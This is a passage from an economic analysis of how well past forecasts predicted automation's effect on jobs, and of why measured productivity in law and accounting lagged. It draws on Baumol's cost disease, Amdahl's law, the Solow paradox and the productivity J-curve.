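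Leontief and Duchin's figure for secretaries in 1982, 4.95 million, is close to the survey's total for secretaries, typists and stenographers, 4.86 million. A fall of 7.2 percent would have taken that total to 4.5 million in 1995, and the actual total was about 3.7 million in 2004. Their forecast fits the decline in that total much better, and may have predicted too small a fall.

Hunt and Hunt expected below-average or average growth for secretaries but wrote that "the absolute number of these jobs will definitely increase". They gave no date, though they thought even ten-year forecasts strained the available methods. The number was rising when they wrote and may have kept rising for some years, but by 2004 it was below its 1982 level. "Definitely" implies a probability of 1, which gets the worst possible Brier score if the event doesn't happen.

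Hunt and Hunt were right to criticize the 500 percent figure, but their own forecast of job growth failed in the long run. Showing that a prediction of job loss has a bad source doesn't show that jobs will grow. They based their forecast mainly on the past growth of clerical work and of the industries that employed clerical workers, and that growth eventually ended.

### Official projections for 2008 to 2018

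The Bureau's later projections are easier to check because Handel lists them alongside the results. The table shows ten of his 27 examples from works on automation. The first column comes from the employer survey, and the others come from the projections series.

| Percent change in jobs | 1999–2009, actual | 2008–18, projected | 2008–18, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | +19.9 | +13.0 | +8.5 |
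| Paralegals and legal assistants | +40.3 | +26.3 | +13.7 |
| Tax preparers | +5.2 | +2.9 | −9.7 |
| Loan officers | +49.0 | +10.1 | −3.5 |
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Journalists and news analysts | −19.6 | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9 | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7 | +17.7 | +32.0 |
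| Interpreters and translators | +193.3 | +22.2 | +49.4 |
| All the occupations Handel collected | +8.5 | +7.8 | +7.5 |
| All US occupations | +10.5 | +10.1 | +6.6 |

The projected total for the group was almost exactly right, but only because large errors canceled out. Across the 26 occupations that can be compared using Handel's table, the projections missed by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Assuming that every occupation would grow by 10.1 percent, the Bureau's projection for all jobs, would have produced an average error of 18.4 points, so the Bureau's detailed research reduced the error by about a fifth. For lawyers and paralegals, however, 10.1 percent was closer to the truth than the Bureau's specific projections.

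The Bureau's projections missed most of the declines. Twelve of the 26 occupations shrank, one of them only slightly, and the Bureau had projected a decline for only four of those twelve. It expected programmers and telemarketers to decline but badly underestimated by how much.

For occupations already losing jobs, the previous decade's trend was often a better guide than the official projection. Five of the 26 occupations had lost more than 15 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2009. Expecting the same percentage loss again would have been more accurate than the official projection for programmers, telemarketers, journalists and ticket agents, but not for welders, whose numbers stabilized. The method does badly for fast-growing occupations. It would have predicted that the number of interpreters would triple again. Five cases are not many, but they fit the record of typists and secretaries,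 whose numbers also kept falling once the decline had started.

### What Frey and Osborne's 47 percent meant

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University argued in 2013 that the Bureau's projections lagged behind technology. Their own estimate, that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, became the best-known number in the debate. Coelli and Borland (2019) examined the method behind that estimate step by step in *Behind the headline number*.

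Frey and Osborne picked 70 of 702 occupations that they felt confident labeling. With a group of machine-learning experts at an Oxford workshop, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks in each job, given enough data. They labeled 37 of the 70 as automatable, including accountants and auditors, paralegals, loan officers and file clerks, and the rest, including lawyers and judges, as not automatable.

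Next they chose nine job characteristics from the O*NET catalogue that they thought would hold back automation. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two creativity (originality and fine arts), and four dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others). They fitted a statistical model relating occupations' scores on these characteristics to the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated.

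Finally, they counted every job in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk, and none of the jobs in other occupations. The 47 percent is therefore the share of jobs in high-risk occupations, not the share expected to be lost. If two equally large occupations have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.75, this rule counts half of their jobs, although the average probability is 70 percent. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland's recalculation gives 64 percent at a cutoff of 0.5, 48 percent at 0.7 and 31 percent at 0.9.

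Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could technically do over some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to predict how many jobs would actually be automated. But they also wrote, somewhat inconsistently, that computers were likely to replace occupations with a high probability of automation "relatively soon". ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 post from a think tank that promotes technology, dropped the qualification and described the study as saying that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs. Handel also calls it a forecast of a 47 percent decline.

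The labeling is the weakest step, and it matters most for professions. O*NET lists interviewing workers, designing record-keeping systems and advising managers among accountants' tasks, and none of these fits easily with full automation in 2013. The experts labeled accountants using their own judgment and fed that label into the model, so the model is not independent evidence for it. The model also contradicts the theory that dexterity protects jobs from automation, on which it was based, because it gave jobs that needed more dexterity higher probabilities of automation.

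### How the probabilities did against employment

Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with the change in employment from 2013 to 2018 in 701 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. They tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly, and did not expect 47 percent of jobs to have gone by then.

Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated more likely to be automated grew a little more slowly than others. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6 percent over five years, and one with a probability of 0 grew by 13 percent. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high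 risk, nearly doubled from 1.14 million to over 2 million between 2013 and 2018.

A much simpler method, which economists have used since 2003, did better. It sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the gap associated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The probabilities reflected the older distinction between routine and other work and added little to it.

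The test is not final, because five years is a short part of "a decade or two" and a machine may be able to do a job long before employers buy it. But the test does show that the probabilities were of little use for forecasting employment over five years, and many readers used them for that purpose.

### Newer exposure scores

Later researchers mostly score tasks instead of whole occupations. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven sets of scores, including their own, and found that they varied widely. The average occupation scores 0.50 on Frey and Osborne's scale, which measures the probability that a whole job is automatable. It scores 0.32 in a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which measures the share of a job's tasks that a language model could fully automate. It scores 0.08 in a 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory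 of Anthropic, which measures roughly the share of tasks that Claude was already handling in late 2025.

Even scores with the same definition can disagree, because no data can settle how much credit to give tasks that a language model can speed up only with extra software. Eloundou's main measure gives these tasks half credit, and gives full credit to tasks that the model can speed up by half on its own. Suppose a lawyer spends 30 percent of the time on tasks that get full credit, 40 percent on tasks that get half credit, and 30 percent on work that AI can't speed up. The score is 0.5 (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4). It would be 0.3 if the tasks that need extra software got no credit, and 0.7 if they got full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the measure with newer AI models and found that this choice decided whether they counted more or fewer exposed workers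 than Eloundou had.

Researchers agree more on who is exposed to AI. Steele and Cruz found that exposure scores published since 2020 tend to be higher for better-paid jobs, as did del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues in *AI and jobs* (2025). This suggests that professionals are more exposed, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider it unclear whether exposure will help or hurt those workers.

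The evidence that these scores predict employment is mixed. Steele and Cruz describe a study of job postings from 2010 to 2018 in which firms with high exposure advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs. A 2025 study of US payrolls found that employment fell by up to 13 percent among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to automation. A 2026 study of four countries found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level jobs better than AI exposure did. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that can be done from home are largely the ones that AI can do (the correlation was 0.7). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent.

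A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at an occupation, especially its youngest workers, and to check whether a conclusion still holds under another scoring method.

### Four kinds of error

Some forecasters misjudged what machines would be able to do. Roessner expected scanners and speech recognition to be in widespread use by 1992 and software that writes itself by 1998. Handel dates the major advances in speech recognition to about 2015, and useful code-writing programs came later. Frey and Osborne underestimated machines when they treated creative work as a barrier to automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that AI has since made huge progress in producing text and images.

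A working machine can also spread more slowly than its makers hope. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that made 350 hamburgers an hour and would supposedly pay for itself in under a year. Some writers concluded that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030, but employment grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Exposure scores don't help predict how quickly a machine will spread, because they leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone buys it.

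Ignoring how lower costs affect demand can change the direction of a forecast. Roessner expected technology to cut the labor needed for each unit of banking work by 59 percent by 2000, reducing clerical jobs from 1.1 million in 1980 to 824,000. He assumed demand would grow along its old trend, however cheap the work became. If the demand elasticity times the pass-through were instead 0.5, extra demand would offset half of the same labor saving (in logarithms), and jobs would rise to about 1.28 million, 17 percent more than in 1980.

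Finally, forecasters often misread what a job consists of. One writer credited tax software with doing the work of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, but Handel found the occupation never had even 100,000 jobs. Roessner's team expected technology to save almost the same share of time in every clerical job in banking, although between 1970 and 1978 telephone operators' share of bank staff had already fallen by 60 percent while computer operators' share had more than doubled. Hunt and Hunt thought the variety of their tasks would protect secretaries, and did not foresee that managers would take over much of the typing.

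The Bureau's two largest misses for office work were its forecasts for programmers and telemarketers. Offshoring and do-not-call lists caused much of the error, so better knowledge of technology would not have prevented these misses. An employment forecast has to account for such causes, even when its purpose is to estimate the effect of a technology.

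## Cost disease as an explanation of weak productivity growth

Between 1987 and 2006, American lawyers adopted word processors, legal databases and email, yet their industry's measured productivity fell. Total factor productivity declined by 1.7 percent a year in legal services and rose by 2.9 percent a year in computer systems design, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor productivity in nonmanufacturing industries, 1987–2006* (2010). Over 19 years, those rates compound to a 28 percent fall in legal services and a 72 percent rise in computer systems design. Of the 42 industries the Bureau compared, only rental and leasing did worse than legal services.

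One explanation is cost disease, in which lawyers' pay keeps up with pay in industries where productivity grows faster, which raises the price of legal work. The theory explains rising legal prices well, but it explains falling productivity less well. Some of that fall may come from the way statisticians measure legal work.

### Law and accounting since 1987

A second set of accounts shows a similar decline. *A Prototype BEA/BLS Industry-Level Production Account for the United States* (Fleck, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) combines output data from one federal agency with labor and capital data from another. It defines output slightly differently from the Bureau, so the first row of the table can't be joined to the others.

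| Total factor productivity, percent a year | Source | Legal services | Computer systems design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2006 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| 1998–2000 | Fleck and colleagues | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2000–07 | Fleck and colleagues | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| 2007–10 | Fleck and colleagues | −2.4 | +3.2 |
| 1998–2010 | Fleck and colleagues | −1.8 | +2.5 |

Fleck and colleagues also break the decline into parts. From 1998 to 2010, measured legal output hardly changed (−0.06 percent a year), although law firms used much more capital, such as computers, software and buildings. Growth in capital should have added 1.68 percentage points a year to output and growth in labor 0.39, while smaller purchases from other industries should have subtracted 0.33. The remaining −1.80 points are the change in total factor productivity.

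The decline continued in later data, probably at a slower rate. From 1997 to 2024, legal services lowered economy-wide productivity growth by 0.014 percentage points a year, while computer systems design raised it by 0.073, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026). Each figure is the industry's productivity growth rate multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. Assuming legal sales equal 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP, productivity in legal services fell by about 0.7 to 0.9 percent a year.

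Output per hour in law did slightly better. A rough measure is the industry's real value added (sales minus purchases from other industries, adjusted for inflation), from FRED's *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*, divided by the hours in FRED's *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. This measure rose 23 percent from 1997 to 2008, then fell 20 percent by 2014. In 2024 it was 7 percent above its 1997 level, a gain of about 0.3 percent a year.

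Accounting has no comparable series for total factor productivity because the federal accounts combine it with other professional services. Its output per hour rose 58 percent from 1997 to 2012, or 3.1 percent a year, according to FRED's *Labor Productivity for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, but in 2024 it was slightly below its 2012 level. The index fell 7 percent in 2013 alone, which looks more like a change in the data than a real fall in productivity. Even from that lower level, output per hour grew less than 0.7 percent a year through 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics discontinued the series in August 2026 because its source data had changed, according to its *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

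Productivity growth in professional and technical services as a whole is much stronger, but the figures include computer systems design. Total factor productivity in the group grew by 2.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2024 and by 1.9 percent in 2025, according to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*. Without computer systems design, the group's contribution to productivity growth in private business fell from 0.29 percentage points a year in 2019–22 to 0.03 in 2022–25. The figures for the whole group are therefore not good evidence that lawyers or accountants have become more productive.

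### Dividing revenue by a price index

Legal work has no natural unit of output, so statisticians estimate output by dividing the industry's revenue by a price index. If revenue rises by 6 percent and prices by 4 percent, real output rises by about 2 percent. When the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured productivity growth is one point too low.

Producer prices for legal services rose by an average of 4.6 percent a year from 2002 to 2008 and 3.0 percent from 2009 to 2018. The annual increase fell suddenly, from 5.2 percent in December 2008 to 2.2 percent a year later, after the financial crisis had cut demand. From December 1996 to December 2025, the average was 4.0 percent, based on FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*. A related index, FRED's *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, slightly more than doubled between March 2009 and October 2026, an average increase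 of 4.2 percent a year. If the two indexes are comparable, legal prices have risen by an average of more than 5 percent a year since 2018.

These indexes mostly track law firms' hourly rates rather than the price of a finished job. Suppose a firm charges $300 an hour and drafts 100 contracts a year at 10 hours each, for $300,000. New software cuts the time to 8 hours per contract, and the firm raises its rate by 5 percent to $315. Each contract now costs $2,520 instead of $3,000, a fall of 16 percent, and output per hour has risen by 25 percent. The firm still drafts 100 contracts, so its revenue is $252,000. A statistician using an index of hourly rates divides that revenue by 1.05 and gets $240,000, an apparent fall in output of 20 percent. Hours also fell by 20 percent, so the measured gain in output per hour is zero.

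The result holds whatever numbers are chosen, because revenue is hours times the hourly rate, and dividing it by the rate gives back the hours. With such an index, output per hour can't rise, however good the software is, and any extra equipment makes total factor productivity fall. The figures from Fleck and colleagues look much like this, with capital adding 1.68 points a year and productivity falling by 1.80.

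The resemblance isn't proof, because the figures would look the same if the new equipment had been worth nothing to clients, or if firms still needed to reorganize before benefiting from it, as in the productivity J-curve. The official index also can't behave exactly like the one in the example, because measured output per hour in law changed a good deal before and after 2008. A price series for complete jobs, such as an uncontested divorce, would help show which explanation is right.

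Discounts may add to the error. According to Georgetown Law's 2016 report on the legal market, firms collected 92.7 percent of their standard hourly rates in 2005 but less than 83 percent in 2016. An index based on standard rates would miss these discounts and overstate inflation by about one percentage point a year.

An index of hourly rates can also miss changes in quality. If a citation checker catches an overruled case, the client gets a better brief, but the hours and the rate stay the same. The index can also overstate lawyers' productivity, because when both sides in a lawsuit spend more hours to reach the same result, the extra hours count as extra output.

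### Baumol's two sectors

The American economist William Baumol set out the theory of cost disease in a 1967 article, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. One of his examples was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor from its five players and which audiences would not want played in half the time.

His model has two sectors that use only labor. In the stagnant sector, output per worker never changes. In the progressive sector, it grows at a constant rate r. If L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers and a and b are constants, output at time t is

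Y₁ = a × L₁ in the stagnant sector, and

Y₂ = b × e^(rt) × L₂ in the progressive sector.

Workers can move, so both sectors must pay the same wage, which rises with productivity in the progressive sector:

W = W₀ × e^(rt).

The cost of a unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker. In the progressive sector this is W₀/b, which stays constant because productivity rises as fast as wages. In the stagnant sector it is (W₀/a) × e^(rt), which rises as fast as wages do. If wages rise by 2 percent a year for 20 years, a unit of stagnant output costs 49 percent more (1.02²⁰ = 1.49), even though output per worker in that sector has not fallen.

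In the model, workers have to move into the stagnant sector if people keep buying the two outputs in the same proportion. Starting from an even split, that sector's share of workers reaches 60 percent after 20 years. Growth in total output per worker equals r times the progressive sector's share of workers, so it slows from 1.0 to 0.8 percent a year over that period. But if buyers are sensitive enough to price, the stagnant sector shrinks instead.

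The assumption about wages fits American data well. The table gives average changes since 1987 for most industries and since 1997 for accounting. The accounting row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2025), and the other rows come from its 2026 edition.

| Percent change a year | Output per hour | Hourly pay and benefits | Labor cost per unit of output |
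|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless telecommunications | +10.7 | +2.0 | −7.9 |
| Software publishers | +9.7 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | +1.7 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Engineering services | +1.1 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| Couriers and messengers | −2.3 | +3.1 | +5.6 |

Productivity growth differs by 13 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, but pay grew faster for couriers than for workers in wireless telecommunications. Pay evidently doesn't depend much on an industry's own productivity, so labor costs per unit of output rise fastest where productivity grows slowest. If pay in law rose about as fast as in accounting and engineering, and output per hour barely changed, legal prices should have risen by a little under 4 percent a year. They rose by 4.0 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because statisticians used legal prices to calculate legal output.

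Legal prices also rose quickly before any of the four tools could have affected them. Consumer prices for legal services rose 31 percent between 1959 and 1967, and by 2017 they were about 24 times their 1959 level, according to FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures*. FRED's *Real personal consumption expenditures* shows that consumers still bought 2.2 times as much in legal services in 2017 as in 1959. That fits Baumol's view that a country can afford a stagnant service as it gets richer, though population growth accounts for most of the increase.

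The movement of workers fits the cost disease model less well. Hours worked in the legal industry fell by about 1.5 percent between 1997 and 2024, while total American employment grew. Clients may have bought fewer legal services as prices rose, which is consistent with the model. Companies may also have hired their own lawyers, whose hours are counted in other industries.

### The same arithmetic inside a job

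A profession can use a very good tool and still look stagnant, because the tool speeds up only some of the tasks. Suppose a share s of the hours goes to tasks that a tool makes k times faster. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − s) hours for the unchanged tasks and s/k hours for the others. Output per hour is therefore multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If tasks that take up 30 percent of working hours are done five times faster, work that took one hour now takes 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 hours, and output per hour rises by about 32 percent (1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32). Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computer processors in 1967.

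| Gain in output per hour | Twice as fast | Five times | Ten times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of hours affected | 18% | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| 50 percent | 33% | 67% | 82% | 100% |
| 90 percent | 82% | 257% | 426% | 900% |

After the fivefold speed-up in the first row, the unchanged tasks take up 92 percent of the remaining time (0.70 ÷ 0.76). A second fivefold speed-up of the tasks that were already accelerated therefore adds only about 7 percent more output per hour. Predictive coding could do little to speed up lawyers' work overall, because document review was a small part of their billed hours.

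A useful tool may therefore slow the rise in prices without stopping it. If the 32 percent gain spreads through a profession over 20 years while wages rise by 49 percent, the labor cost of a unit of work still rises by 13 percent (1.49 ÷ 1.32 = 1.13). Once everyone has the tool, that cost rises at the full 2 percent a year again.

The formula assumes that the tool creates no new work. If checking the machine's output takes a tenth of the original hours, the total becomes 0.86 hours and the gain falls from 32 to 16 percent. The gain would fall further if lawyers wrote longer documents because drafting is easier. A forecaster can lower the estimate of g, the rise in labor productivity, to account for this extra work before calculating the effect on employment.

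### What the theory takes as given

Baumol assumed that productivity in one of his sectors doesn't grow and worked out the consequences, so his model can't explain why an industry is stagnant. Saying that productivity in law will keep growing slowly because law suffers from cost disease repeats the assumption without giving a reason for it. The quintet is a special case because the audience pays for the playing itself. Some legal work is similar, such as questioning a witness or comforting a client, but clients pay for document review to get the findings, not for the reading itself.

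The model also predicts flat productivity in the stagnant sector, but in law productivity fell by 1.7 percent a year, which cost disease alone can't explain. Some or all of that decline must come from mismeasured output, from spending on equipment that did not pay off, or from lawyers doing more work for the same result. Measured productivity has also fallen in construction, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports no consensus on whether the cause is measurement, regulation or a real decline.

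Industries can also stop being stagnant. Of the 42 industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' comparison, 21 had falling total factor productivity in 1990–95, 19 in 1995–2000 and 14 in 2000–06. The economists Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth found that after 1995 labor productivity grew about as fast in American services as in the whole economy, and they declared Baumol's disease cured. Accounting did well in those years and then stalled, so a forecaster who classified it as progressive in 2012 would have been wrong about the next twelve years.

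Another reply concerns Baumol's prediction that growth would slow across the whole economy. In 2001 the economist Nicholas Oulton showed that moving workers into an industry with slow productivity growth can raise overall growth if the industry sells to other businesses and its productivity is growing at all. Law firms get most of their revenue from businesses, but whether their productivity is growing depends on how much of its measured decline is real.

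### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Recent work on AI and growth applies Baumol's argument to tasks instead of industries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that even very rapid progress at some tasks may do little for growth if other essential tasks are hard to improve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links and expect them to make any acceleration in growth gradual. In law, ruling on a motion could be a weak link, since faster drafting does not shorten the weeks a judge takes to decide.

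Pascual Restrepo takes the opposite view of the long run in *We Won't Be Missed*. In his model, computers can eventually do all the work that is essential to growth, so the bottlenecks are temporary. The disagreement is partly about time, because even a temporary bottleneck can hold back a profession for decades. Law and custom may also reserve some tasks for people after machines can do them.

Early data are encouraging but can't settle this dispute. In data up to 2023, researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth, saved more labor and charged lower prices, but the researchers did not claim that AI was the cause.

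The share of a profession's hours that AI affects, s, matters more to a forecast than how fast AI does each task. If AI does the tasks that fill 30 percent of hours five times faster, productivity rises by 32 percent. Making those tasks instant would increase the gain to 43 percent, while extending the fivefold speed-up to half of the hours would increase it to 67 percent. The earlier office tools each affected a fairly fixed set of tasks, so their gains leveled off. If AI keeps spreading to new tasks, s will keep rising, and past productivity growth in law will be a poor guide to g.

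## Reorganization of work as an explanation of the delay

In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was writing about the whole economy, but the same was true of offices. *Beyond Computation*, a 2000 review article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, cites research by Stephen Roach showing that computer investment per white-collar worker in American services rose several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989, while measured output per worker hardly changed. Economists call this the Solow paradox. One explanation is that a tool raises productivity only after firms change who does what.

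A simpler explanation is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists this first among proposed answers. In growth studies using data from the 1970s and 1980s, the estimated contribution of computers to output growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in national totals. This could account for much of the paradox without any delay, so evidence for reorganization has to come from how firms used their computers.

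### How factories adopted electric motors

The economic historian Paul David proposed the best-known parallel in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Electric motors began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s. By 1900 they still supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. By 1929 they supplied about 78 percent.

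In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building and powered the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarizing David's argument, explains that this gained them almost nothing. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-story buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them.

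Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated after the First World War, about forty years after the first motors. David found faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups in 1919–29 than in the decade before. The exception, transportation equipment, had grown unusually fast in the earlier decade.

The parallel with factory electrification supports reorganization as the mechanism better than it supports a forty-year delay. A factory owner had to abandon or rebuild an expensive building to benefit fully from electricity, but a law firm can give everyone a word processor without altering its offices. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau 2005) also found that electricity spread more widely than computers and that productivity growth slowed more in the computer era.

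### Which firms gained most from computers

Comparing firms that bought similar machines gives stronger evidence than a historical parallel. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared growth in computer use with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers contributed about as much as they cost when growth was measured over one year, and up to five times as much when it was measured over five to seven years.

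One would expect that pattern if firms need years to retrain people and redesign their work. But errors in measuring a firm's computers distort one-year changes more than long-run changes, so more accurate measurement over longer periods could explain part of the increase.

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) measured organization directly by surveying about 400 large firms on who made decisions, how skilled the workers were and how much the firm invested in skills. Firms with more computers tended to have broader jobs, better-educated workers and self-managing teams.

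Returns to computers also varied with how firms were organized. In firms that delegated more decisions than the median firm, output responded 13 percent more strongly to additional computers. Firms in the top half for both computers and delegation were 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one. These differences are modest, and good managers might both buy computers and delegate well. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge that factories with advanced technology were often more productive even before they installed it. Their attempts to correct for this raised the estimated benefit of computers, but they had few good statistical tools for doing so.

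Their review also describes a medical manufacturer, given the pseudonym "MacroMed", that bought flexible computer-controlled machines to offer more varied products. It gave workers more authority and stopped paying them by the piece. But the workers had learned never to stop a machine to change products, and they ran the new equipment much like the old. MacroMed eventually moved the machines to a new site with hand-picked young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

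A tool can pay off before work is reorganized around it. Baxter, a hospital supplier, spent $30 million on a system that let hospitals order electronically, much as e-filing lets lawyers enter documents themselves. The system saved $10–15 million a year and cost about $3 million a year to run, so Baxter recovered its investment in about three to four years. Baxter later used the data to manage hospitals' stockrooms, and its managers believed that extra sales were worth more than the direct savings.

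### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization takes working time that could have gone into products for sale. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this distorts measured productivity. In the pattern the title names, statisticians understate productivity while firms make unmeasured complementary investments, such as retraining and new procedures, and overstate it later when those investments pay off.

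Suppose a law office works 20,000 hours a year and drafts 2,000 contracts. In the first year after buying new software, it spends 2,000 hours building templates and training staff. For the next five years, the templates let it draft 60 extra contracts a year.

| | Hours drafting | Hours reorganizing | Contracts | Measured contracts per 100 hours | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
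| Year 1 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Years 2 to 6 | 20,000 | 0 | 2,060 | 10.3 | 10.0 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1 because the templates don't count as output. The corrected figure treats them as an asset worth the 200 contracts that the office gave up to make them. From year 2 the templates do work that would otherwise take 600 hours a year, so the corrected figure is 2,060 contracts from 20,600 hours of input, or 10 per 100 hours. The gain in output per hour worked is real, but statisticians overstate total factor productivity because they credit the extra contracts to greater efficiency instead of to the templates. Over five years the office gains 300 contracts in return for the 200 it gave up.

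For a whole economy, the yearly understatement of total factor productivity growth is approximately

m × v × (i − c),

where m is the unmeasured investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, v is measured investment as a share of output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and c is the growth rate of the capital it has built up. If firms spend 2 percent of output on software, add $9 of unmeasured investment per dollar, and increase spending 3 points faster than their stock of software grows, the error is 0.54 percentage points a year (9 × 0.02 × 3). It disappears when i equals c and reverses when investment slows.

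The value of m is the weakest part of the calculation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a dollar of software is associated with $10 of market value, they attribute the other $9 to unmeasured investment and adjustment costs. But investors may also value a firm highly because it has little competition. The $10 figure comes from an earlier estimate of about $12, with a margin of error of roughly $4 to $20.

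On these assumptions, true total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' revised abstract. The gap was 15.9 percent by the end of 2017, according to the version Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson published in 2021. Software accounted for most of the gap. Research and development spending was large, but it made almost no difference because it had grown steadily for decades.

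The correction doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, measured annual growth fell by 1.23 percentage points from 1995–2004 to 2005–2017, and corrected growth fell by 1.68 points. The later totals are smaller but support the same conclusion, because most of the gap between measured and corrected productivity had already appeared by 2004.

### Factories that adopted AI

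Researchers have since looked for a J-curve inside individual businesses. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American factories, which found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021. This was before chatbots like ChatGPT, and the AI was mostly software for prediction and machine vision. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects by scoring each factory on an index of AI use. The losses below are for a factory or firm that scores one standard deviation higher on the index.

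| Method | Loss of total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Comparing similar factories in 2021 | 1.33% |
| Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Comparing factories by whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise | About 44% |

The third method tries to isolate adoption that happened only because a factory had the necessary expertise. It applies to about 3 percent of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. It also assumes that a manager's answer about AI expertise is connected to how well the factory runs only through adoption. The losses of 1 to 2 percent are therefore a better basis for a forecast.

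By 2021, manufacturers that had used AI in 2017 and were still operating had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker than other surviving firms. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over those four years, while the sector's employment fell by 1.5 percent. Leaving out firms that closed makes the recovery look better than it was, and the pandemic may have favored firms that already relied on digital tools. The data also can't show when, or whether, the gains exceeded the earlier losses.

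Measurement error explains only part of the initial dip. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, so disruption caused some of the lost output. In the law office example, the work that would have produced the missing contracts created a useful asset instead, but a factory that stops production to fix a badly installed system may gain nothing from the lost time.

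Factories at least 25 years old lost the most. They abandoned some practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline staff and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that abandoning these practices accounts for about half of the older factories' losses. Changing how people work can therefore cause the dip as well as end it. An established professional office may lose more than a new one.

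### Reorganizing a professional office

These samples are of large companies and factories, not law or accounting firms. The closest studies in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's review are of banks, where computers' effects on skills and wages depended on whether managers also redesigned the work. Applying the reorganization explanation to lawyers and accountants is therefore partly an inference, though the history of office tools offers some support.

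Typing is the clearest example. Firms could close their typing pools only after people agreed to type their own documents, which helps explain why secretarial jobs took so long to decline.

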